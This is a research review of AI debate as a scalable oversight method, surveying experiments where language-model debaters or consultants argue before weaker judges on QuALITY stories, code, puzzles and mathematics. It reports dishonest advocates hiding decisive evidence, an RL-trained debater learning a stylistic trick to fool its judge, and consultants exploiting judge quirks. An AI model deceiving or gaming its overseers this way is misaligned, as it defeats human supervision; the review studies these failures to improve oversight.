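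In the human debate, the judge assigned the right answer a probability of only 30% after the opening speeches. The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge's final probability was 99%.

The human consultant defended the wrong answer over eleven speeches. The judge asked for the first and last lines of the story, for Pashkov's own thoughts, and for the evidence a dishonest debater would use to argue the other side. The consultant conceded that the Cubans end up under arrest and quoted the passage where Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never the one where he plants it. The judge suspected that something was missing but chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

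### Confidence and mistakes

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and the share of their verdicts that were right, with verdicts grouped by confidence. In human debates, the average gap was 11 percentage points. When judges were less than 90% sure, they were too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every setting. Even in human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, which is a worry if a developer plans to act only on confident verdicts.

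Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each kind, and tagged the causes. A session could have several. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition of the judge's. A quarter of the failed debates ended after a single round, before anyone could answer the opening speeches. Another 8% ended immediately after the judge switched sides. Requiring one more round in such cases would be an easy fix.

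In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Across all sessions, consultants hid decisive evidence in about one consultancy in seven, and honest debaters failed to bring out important evidence in about one debate in fourteen.

The researchers expect the gap to widen with skill, because better debaters would find the missing evidence and better consultants would hide it more cleverly. But better dishonest debaters would also find better distractions, and Michael and colleagues conceded that there might be strong dishonest strategies their students had not discovered.

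### GPT-4 as debater

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. One reason is that GPT-4 lied poorly, so an opponent had little to add. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended a wrong one (87%), because they remained doubtful even when there was no lie to detect.

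GPT-4 was also a poor opponent. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. In the debate about Pashkov, both copies of GPT-4 kept returning to the line about disturbances near the United States until the judge complained that they were going in circles and ended with 65% confidence in the right answer.

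Michael and colleagues took the contrast between GPT-4 and the students as evidence that debate gets better, and consultancy worse, as the arguers improve. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 and the students differ in much besides skill, and neither GPT-4 setting differed significantly from the human ones. Later work on the same task varied persuasiveness directly. Khan and colleagues did this by selecting arguments, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did it by training the debaters.

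### Finding evidence and following an argument

The human results are decent evidence that an opponent brings out facts that a lone adviser would hide, but much weaker evidence that debate lets people supervise a system that reasons better than they do. The judges and debaters in the 2023 experiment were the same 19 people, so there was no capability gap between them. Any judge could have answered most of the questions by reading the story.

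The reasoning was also fairly short. *L-Eval* (2023) reused some of the QuALITY stories to test language models and found that extracting paragraphs from the text was enough to solve most of the questions. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, but 3.5% of a story was still usually enough to settle them. They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. That is expected when a few quotations can end most disputes, and it is little evidence about arguments with hundreds of steps.

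A judge that cannot see the source text has a different handicap from one that lacks ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had three language models look for errors in written answers, with and without the source text. The strongest model without the source did worse than a mid-tier model with it. Without the source, the models flagged 73–80% of the text of an error-free answer as wrong, compared with 25–57% with it. If extra ability cannot make up for a missing text, then a judge's improvement when shown the text does not measure how well it handles difficult reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly warns that verified quotations and privileged access limit how far QuALITY experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. Results have been less encouraging in tests where the judge sees everything the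 debaters see.

The hidden-text results also depend on the software that checks quotations. Khan and colleagues pointed out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, leaving the judge with one debater's word against the other's. The judge also has to heed the software's marks, which show whether a quotation has been verified. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge not to trust unverified quotations, but Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed them despite such a warning.

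Some true answers are hard to support with quotations. A character's motive, for instance, may emerge only from the whole plot. This difficulty was a factor in 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong. Language models also learn facts in training that they cannot trace to any document, and a quotation checker cannot help with those.

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested debates about evidence that the debaters could not quote to the judge. Pairs of vision-language models argued over questions about an image before a judge that could read only text and so relied on their descriptions and arguments. The models debated only questions on which they disagreed, each defending the answer it had given. On these questions, the four models were right 30.7–55.0% of the time on their own. The judge was right 46.5–59.9% of the time after consultancies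 and 58.6–60.5% after debates, depending on which model took part. With the best model, debate beat consultancy by only 0.6 points.

So a judge can benefit from testimony it cannot check. But this judge had more than four times as many parameters as each debater and came from a family of models built for reasoning, so it may well have been the best reasoner of the three. The debaters were also sincere, so they had no reason to describe an object that wasn't in the picture, whereas a dishonest debater would be free to invent one if there were no quotation checker.

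## Debaters selected or trained to be more persuasive

Debate can supervise increasingly capable systems only if being right remains an advantage as debaters on both sides become more persuasive.

Suppose two copies of the same debater argue before a fixed judge, and let p be the probability that the judge picks the right answer. The protocol assumption is that p is above one half and does not fall as the debater becomes more persuasive. We can also express p as an Elo gap, which is the debater's rating when it defends right answers minus its rating when it defends wrong ones. The judge is right about 76% of the time when the gap is 200 points and half the time when it is zero.

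### Choosing the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues tested the assumption on QuALITY questions with 20 debaters, which they made from four language models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude) by optimizing arguments for persuasiveness to different degrees. In best-of-N, the debater wrote several drafts and used the one that GPT-4-Turbo rated most likely to win over the judge. GPT-4-Turbo rated each draft alongside a one-line placeholder for the opponent's argument. In one example, the chosen draft scored 99.98% and another scored 95%. The researchers also tried critique-and-refinement, in which a critic with access to the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote its argument.

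The debaters then played a tournament of 40 matches with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each match covered 291 questions, with the debaters swapping sides. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater also argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more often right when the debater was more persuasive. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, and their accuracy also rose with the debaters' persuasiveness, which suggests that the debaters were not just appealing to the quirks of one judge.

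To compare protocols, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 for all the debaters and consultants.

| What the judge gets | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | not tested |

For the model judge, debate closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story, while consultancy closed about an eighth. The human judges were 21 paid annotators who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Their 60% baseline is only a rough comparison, because it came from a separate set of 24 questions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when people read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could question the debaters or consultant (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate.

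These results were better than those of Michael and colleagues, whose human judges did no better with GPT-4 debaters than with GPT-4 consultants. But Khan and colleagues' honest debater still chose its quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

### Persuasive consultants and a credulous judge

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as best-of-N selection made consultants more persuasive. Consultants defending wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggested that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selection mainly improved their defence of wrong ones.

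But part of this decline follows from how often the judge agreed with the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If 50 out of 100 consultancies defend the wrong answer and the judge accepts 90, at least 40 verdicts must be wrong, even if all 10 rejections are correct. A consultant's skill was measured by how often the judge accepted its answer, whether right or wrong, so once that rate is above 50%, any further increase lowers the highest accuracy the judge could achieve. In a debate, the judge has to reject one side, so a tendency to agree cannot have this effect on its own.

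The decline is still a reason to be wary of giving a credulous judge a one-sided adviser, but it is weaker evidence of how a more sceptical judge would do with the same consultants.

### How much pressure the debaters were under

The upward trend for debate also needs careful interpretation, because a debater's rating depended mostly on which language model it used. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 won 82% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8. But GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won only 53% against the same model with best-of-4, and GPT-4-Turbo that rewrote its arguments using 16 critiques won 50.4% against the same model without this step.

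The comparison is therefore largely between weak and strong models, which differ in more than persuasiveness. Stronger debaters invented fewer quotations, repeated themselves less, and used longer, genuine quotations. These improvements would help a judge even if persuasiveness itself did nothing for the truth. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among GPT-4-level debaters.

People also judged debates less accurately when the debaters were GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude 2.1, rated −60 and 79, than when they were GPT-4-Turbo, rated 141. Accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, even though their ratings were further apart than those of Claude and GPT-4-Turbo, so people and language models evidently find different things persuasive. Across the experiments with GPT-4 models, human accuracy in debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92%, including in an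 early run with no selection of arguments. The questions differed between runs, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Another difficulty is that models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded. This makes the judge look more accurate than it would be with a deceptive debater, which would not concede. Khan and colleagues chose their prompts by how often debaters won, because choosing them by judge accuracy would have favoured concessions. They also acknowledged that RLHF had given their models a tendency towards honesty, and that debate might not suit deceptive models.

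When GPT-4-Base scored the drafts instead of GPT-4-Turbo, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate and the link between debater skill and judge accuracy weakened. This is weak evidence that best-of-N wasn't mainly exploiting the judge's weaknesses. If it had been, selecting drafts with the judge's own model should have lowered accuracy more than selecting with a different one. The evidence is weak because GPT-4-Base was strongly biased towards answers in a particular position, so it may have been worse at choosing arguments.

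### Training debaters with reinforcement learning

Best-of-N leaves the debater unchanged. In 2023, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train debaters on the same task (Radhakrishnan, 2023, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). Two copies of a fine-tuned Claude 2 each wrote one speech without seeing the other's. Each copy's reward was based on the judge's log-odds for its assigned answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's probability to the other's. The winner's reward was therefore as large as the loser's penalty.

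Reinforcement learning and best-of-N each made the debaters more persuasive, and combining them increased persuasiveness further. In an initial version with an untrained judge, however, the debater learned the stylistic trick of opening its case for a wrong answer by saying that the correct one might seem right at first glance, but that a closer look favoured its own. Radhakrishnan addressed this by training the judge alongside the debater on questions with known answers.

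On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%, even after training. These figures compare successive versions of the judge, averaged over debaters of different strengths, so they mostly show that the judge improved. The assumption concerns a fixed judge, and for any one version of the judge, accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' skill. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited abilities were the likely reason and did not regard the result as clearly bad news. Still, the predicted trend did not clearly appear, and this was a more direct test than the tournament because it varied persuasiveness through training as well as selection.

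The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on the difference in rating between the honest and dishonest debaters, though training made the judge less sensitive to it. When the honest debater was much weaker, the advantage of arguing for the truth was not enough to make up the difference.

### Training with a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed and used a longer debate. Each side gave an opening speech, then a second speech after reading the opponent's opening. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo. The judge was the more capable model, so the debaters' only advantage was that they could read the story.

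GPT-4-Turbo needed fine-tuning to serve as the judge because it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants had any training. In preliminary tests, its error rate also rose by ten percentage points when the dishonest speech began and ended by restating the question with its own answer. After fine-tuning on human judges' verdicts and confidence levels from earlier debates and consultancies, it gave well-calibrated probabilities and this tactic stopped working.

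The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4-Turbo debates. They were then trained with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely. To create the pairs, one debater wrote two versions of its opening speech and, for each of these, two versions of its second speech. This produced four complete debates for the judge to score. The score for a second speech was the judge's confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate, and the score for an opening was the average over the two debates that contained it.

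Ordinary DPO uses only which of two speeches was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the judge's confidence was C₀ after one speech and C₁ after the other, they trained the model to prefer the first with probability σ(7(C₀ − C₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Confidences of 70% and 50% give a target of about 80%, while 51% and 50% give only 52%, so a trivial difference in the judge's opinion has little influence on the debater.

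After training, the final debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the same debater also rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶) on 433 questions kept out of training. The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters had received no reward for making it accurate. This is the best evidence from the hidden-text task that training debaters to win can make a fixed judge more accurate, but the effect is small and was found with only one small debater model.

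### What the consultants could do without an opponent

More skilful advocates might help the judge by presenting better evidence for both answers, so an improvement in debate does not prove that the opponent caused it. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained consultants to convince the judge without an opponent, and presented their speeches in three ways.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy across training | Trend with skill |
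|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% | none detected |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% | none detected |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% | none detected |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with replies | 77% | upward |

Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing A's consultant, and answer B a 70% chance after hearing B's. In single consultancy, the judge hears only one consultant and would accept whichever answer that consultant defended. Ensembled consultancy averages the two estimates for A, 80% and 30% (the chance left for A when B gets 70%), and picks A with 55%. Double consultancy also lets the judge compare the evidence directly. It closes seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate, though neither consultant sees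 what the other has said.

The team's preliminary experiments raised an even more serious problem. These used 16 debaters, built from Llama 2 and Mixtral models with different training and amounts of best-of-N sampling, and each side gave one speech. The judge was more accurate with stronger debaters, as the assumption predicts. But double consultancy did not differ significantly from debate in accuracy (p = 0.38), and its accuracy rose with skill at almost the same rate. This suggests that two good advocates can produce the upward trend without a debate.

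This also casts doubt on the usual reading of the earlier tournament. Khan and colleagues compared debate with single consultancy, which differs from debate in several ways. In consultancy, the judge sees evidence for only one answer, has nothing to compare it with, and can be too agreeable. The upward trend they found may therefore have little to do with the debaters' replies to one another. Their model judge was most accurate after only one or two rounds.

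In the final paper, with two speeches per side, the judge became more accurate as debaters improved but not as consultants did, even in double consultancy. However, finding a significant trend in one protocol and not in another does not show that the two trends differ.

New single-speech experiments in the same paper give a better answer. When each side speaks only once, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the speakers were trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultant. Speakers therefore seem to learn something useful from training to beat an opponent that they don't learn from training only to convince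 a judge.

The trained speakers' use of quotes suggests a possible explanation. After DPO, the final debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. An assertion without evidence looks worse beside a well-supported case for the other answer, and only the debaters faced that comparison during training.

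Arnesen and colleagues also scored the speeches with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. Across stages of training, win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants appear to have learned more than the debaters did about the quirks of the judge they trained against.

None of this shows that rebuttal, which is central to Irving and colleagues' case for debate, helps the judge. The judge was as accurate after one speech per side as after two, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that replies affected its decisions. In these experiments, debate seems to help because the judge can compare two cases and because debaters trained for that comparison learn to present evidence. The preliminary finding still seriously challenges any claim that more persuasive debaters help the judge by refuting each other.

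### Assigned sides and a free choice of answer

The debaters did not choose which answer to defend in any of these experiments. The results therefore measure how well a model argues for the correct answer when told to, but not whether it would choose to defend that answer.

Arnesen and colleagues' training method shows why. Each preference pair contained two speeches for the same answer. If that answer was wrong, the debater still learned from the more convincing speech and never learned that the other answer was better. Radhakrishnan likewise rewarded debaters for their arguments on an assigned side. This kind of training makes a model better at arguing for both true and false answers, even if it helps more with true ones.

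Whether a debater that is free to choose its side will argue for the truth depends on how the judge's errors are distributed across questions. Suppose the judge is 76% accurate because the truth has a 76% chance of winning on every question. A debater trying to win should always choose the truth. If instead the truth always wins on 76 questions out of 100 and always loses on the other 24, the judge is still 76% accurate, but a debater that can predict the verdicts should choose the wrong answer on those 24. This can happen however large the truth's average advantage is.

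The debater also has to know which answer is right. Arnesen and colleagues asked the version of their debater trained only to imitate transcripts which side it would rather defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. They used these choices to sort the questions by difficulty. The model had not been trained to answer the questions, so the 66% doesn't measure whether debate training makes a model honest. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right in 82.5% of debates on questions where the model had chosen correctly and 65.7% where it had chosen wrongly.

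The second figure is encouraging because, on questions where the model's own choice was wrong, the debate verdict would have gone against that choice about two times in three. Rewarding the model for choosing the winning side might therefore have corrected more errors than it reinforced. But these verdicts come from debates with assigned sides, before any such training. That training would also reward the model for finding cases like the remaining third, where the wrong answer wins.

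At the end of 2024, Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that a main gap in the evidence was whether debate could make the trained model itself more accurate. The experiments had shown that it could make a supervisor more accurate, but had not shown this for the model. Testing it requires letting debaters propose their own answers and measuring how often those answers are correct.

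## Judges who see everything but reason less well

The judge in the QuALITY experiments could not read the story, but debate theory is mainly about a judge who can see the whole problem and cannot reason as far as the debaters. Debaters then have no hidden evidence to reveal, so they can help only by reasoning better than the judge, for example by pointing out a flaw the judge would have missed. Debate has to beat direct answering, where the judge answers alone, because arguments can also mislead a judge who would otherwise have been right.

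### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024, using two-answer versions of 128 questions from each of nine existing question sets. In three of the sets, only the debaters could read a source text. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters could, and the questions covered grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, college-level general knowledge and graduate-level science. The ninth set had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

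Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The table compares how each judge did after a debate with how it did when answering alone.

| Judge | Source text hidden | Everything visible (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
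| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges for the right-hand column, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 a little or not at all, and GPT-3.5's result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing several judges. On the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but those consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

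Kenton and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair to debate, because developers tune models to answer questions and not to judge arguments. They suggested training models to judge. Among simpler remedies, giving the judge up to six worked examples made no significant difference, and neither did changing the number of rounds. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either changed nothing or made it less accurate. The researchers guessed that a weak judge that works through the problem gives less weight to the debaters' better reasoning.

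### Chosen sides and stronger debaters

When consultants could choose which answer to defend, judges believed them about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the consultants' mistakes along with their correct answers. In open debate, where an opponent always contests the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the mistakes but also rejected slightly more of the correct answers.

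Open debate did not raise overall accuracy, because most of the chosen answers were correct and the judge was wrong whenever it rejected a correct one. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate after open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. But open debate gave correct answers a bigger advantage over incorrect ones, which matters more if the verdicts will be used as rewards.

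Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strengths in debates with one speech per side. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer. But when the judge saw everything, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, and the judge's accuracy hardly depended on who was debating. Stronger debaters made more difference on the hidden-text tasks, where the judge has to rely on what they choose to quote. The upward trend that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY may therefore come largely from better debaters finding better evidence.

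The judge's ability seems to matter more. On questions about common misconceptions, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better in debates as their general ability rose, but debaters did not do better as theirs rose.

### A negative result and a faulty benchmark

Multiple-choice questions poorly represent the work developers want to supervise, in which a model produces its own solution. Elasky and Nakasako tested debates about such solutions in February 2026, using Python programming tasks and visual puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. Showing the judge the proposed solutions without any arguments worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

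Debate reduced the judge's accuracy most when both proposers were wrong. On the programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini proposing and GPT-5-nano judging, the judge was right in 62% of these cases when the proposers argued separately and in 11% when they debated. In the debates, each proposer had an answer to the other's objections, and the judge tended to conclude that one of them must be right.

In a later paper, Elasky and colleagues put much of the blame on the programming benchmark. They found at least one problem in 646 of its 1,140 original tasks. One task asks for a series with as many entries as there are days in a date range, counting both end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test passes only if the series has nine entries. Both models in a debate can therefore follow the instructions and persuade the judge, but still be marked wrong. The February experiments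 used a version of the benchmark with some of these faults already fixed.

The visual puzzles have exact solutions, so faulty tests cannot explain the results on them. With one proposer and a critic, the GPT-5-nano judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. Debate won only one comparison, in which the speakers picked the best of four drafts for each speech and the judge was right 80.1% of the time after debate and 75.0% after consultancy.

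### A critic that can agree

For the later paper, published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues chose 976 competitive-programming problems with more reliable tests, and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. In these puzzles, a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The proposer writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, in which neither has to argue for something it thinks is false, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

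The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for correct solutions with the equivalent score for incorrect ones. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores zero on the incorrect solutions, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5 even if 90% of the solutions are correct.

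Elasky and colleagues added olympiad-style mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post they rewrote in June 2026. They had left the mathematics out of the paper because models often reached the right final number through bad reasoning, so a critic could be right about the argument but wrong about the answer. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models.

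| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
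| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and had no detectable effect for the other two. Those two tests could have missed a benefit of less than about three to five points. In mathematics, the larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing did better with debate than with consultancy.

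In mathematics, debate helped the gpt-oss judge only in comparison with a one-sided defence. The judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer had defended it, and 0.746 after a debate, so adding a critic undid the harm of the defence but left the judge no better off than with no speeches at all. Compared with showing the solution alone, debate produced a sizeable gain only for the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen judges, and the larger Qwen judge's gain fell from 17 points on code to five in mathematics.

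The critic mostly helped by exposing wrong solutions. When the larger Qwen judge saw the critic's opinion as well as the solution to a programming problem, it accepted 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and about as many of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles that it could not solve. The critic's opinion made it accept 33 points more of these correct solutions, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

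### A better critic and a judge who checks

Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this doesn't guarantee that a critic will be useful. In the May paper, the stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems and were right 76–91% of the time when checking solutions. Every pairing showed this gap, including the two that gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 to compare how well the critic and a judge that saw only the solution could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings where debate helped. It scored slightly lower in the gpt-oss pairing and less than one point higher in the smaller Qwen pairing, so the judge in those pairings had little to gain from the critic's arguments.

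The researchers then gave the larger Qwen pairing's programming debates to a stronger judge, the 122B model that had argued them. The score after debate stayed at about 0.84, but the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, which cut the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt for the original judge also raised the consultancy score and reduced the benefit to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate for that pairing. With both changes, the benefit fell to 1.9 points and was not statistically significant.

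A better critic is not enough if the judge does not check its claims. An earlier version of the blog post describes a programming problem that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's code treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the code. When a critic objected, the judge worked through the objection, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the code.

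In another case, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when n was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, although the program had no such rule, and then confidently overruled the critic.

The researchers reviewed samples of verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67% and 53%. The three judges that benefited from debate checked at least 88% of the time in both formats.

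This evidence comes from five pairings, and the two that failed had both a critic with no advantage and a judge who checked less. It therefore can't show whether a judge who checks carefully could benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether a judge who checks less could benefit from a much better one. Reviewing correct verdicts also provides little evidence about how judges behave when they are about to make a mistake.

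In the June version of the post, Elasky and colleagues are more sceptical about the checking. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably just rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. That seems too strong, because a judge that always copied the critic would score zero whenever the critic was wrong. But questions that mislead a critic are also likely to be harder for the judge, so these figures don't show how much independent judgement remained.

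### What rebuttals added

In the pairings that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time with or without the speeches that followed the first critique. Arnesen and colleagues had also found little benefit from replies on QuALITY. For labelling a single solution, one independent critique gives nearly the same result as a full debate with less computation.

This may not hold in training, where debaters can learn to make better use of a reply. When Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate in 2026, letting the proposer answer the critic helped most when they had deliberately weakened the judge.

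A second adviser did not replace a critic on these tasks. On QuALITY, showing the judge a separate case for each answer closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant who wrote and defended its own solution raised the larger Qwen judge's score by two points, which was not significant, and lowered the smallest judge's score by almost six. The setups differ, since the two programming consultants could both defend correct solutions or both defend wrong ones. Still, it makes sense that another advocate helps much less when the judge has all the evidence and needs help finding a mistake in it than when the judge lacks evidence.

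### Objections to the score and the critic

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections on the forum where Elasky and colleagues posted their results. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate because it is higher for judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random has about 0.40, although neither can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept, so it could score lower than debate for this reason alone.

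Elasky and colleagues replied that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing accepted 79.0% of code solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges who accepted solutions at random at those rates would have scored 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in leniency explains about one of the 14 points. Elasky and colleagues also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, which leniency alone cannot raise. Debate improved it by 13 to 14 points in the three pairings that had gained on code and logic, and by about six points in the two that had gained in mathematics.

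This reply largely answers the objection, and the new measure is also more relevant to training. In Rad and colleagues' model, the advantage of being correct sets the direction of training, and a 14-point gain in balanced accuracy raises that advantage by 28 points. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 8 to 11 points in the same three pairings, so it understates the benefit.

The other objection was that this isn't really debate, because a critic who may agree with the proposer has no reason to mislead the judge. The critic and judge together then amount to a more elaborate grader. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is collaborative. They chose it because it allows a fairer comparison with a consultant who also believes what it says, and they plan to train models in both this format and a zero-sum one. In the collaborative version they propose, a proposer and critic who agree earn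 nothing, and both lose points if they are wrong.

I think this objection is more serious. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use honest advice from a better-informed critic, but debate is supposed to work when one adviser is lying.

 

In the three pairings that gained on code and logic, the judge with the critic's help scored within three points of the critic itself. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its labels directly, without a judge. The judge is worth having only if it can catch a critic that is mistaken or dishonest, but recall was low when the critic was wrong. The proposer, critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots. The 2024 debates did include a side arguing for the wrong answer, but they improved little or not at all on direct answering.

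### How competent the judge has to be

A judge does not need to be able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on its own yet gained 14 points from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. This fits the theory, in which the judge has to settle only one small disputed step. But the judge must be able to carry out the check that the critic proposes, such as tracing a short program on one input, and must change its verdict if the check fails.

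Telling a judge to check more does not make up for weak reasoning. The larger Qwen judge was originally prompted to distrust the proposer and work through its own test. In some debates where both sides had correctly endorsed the solution, it made up a counterexample, got the arithmetic wrong and rejected the solution. Removing these instructions improved its judging of consultancies but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because the gpt-oss judge then produced badly formatted verdicts more often.

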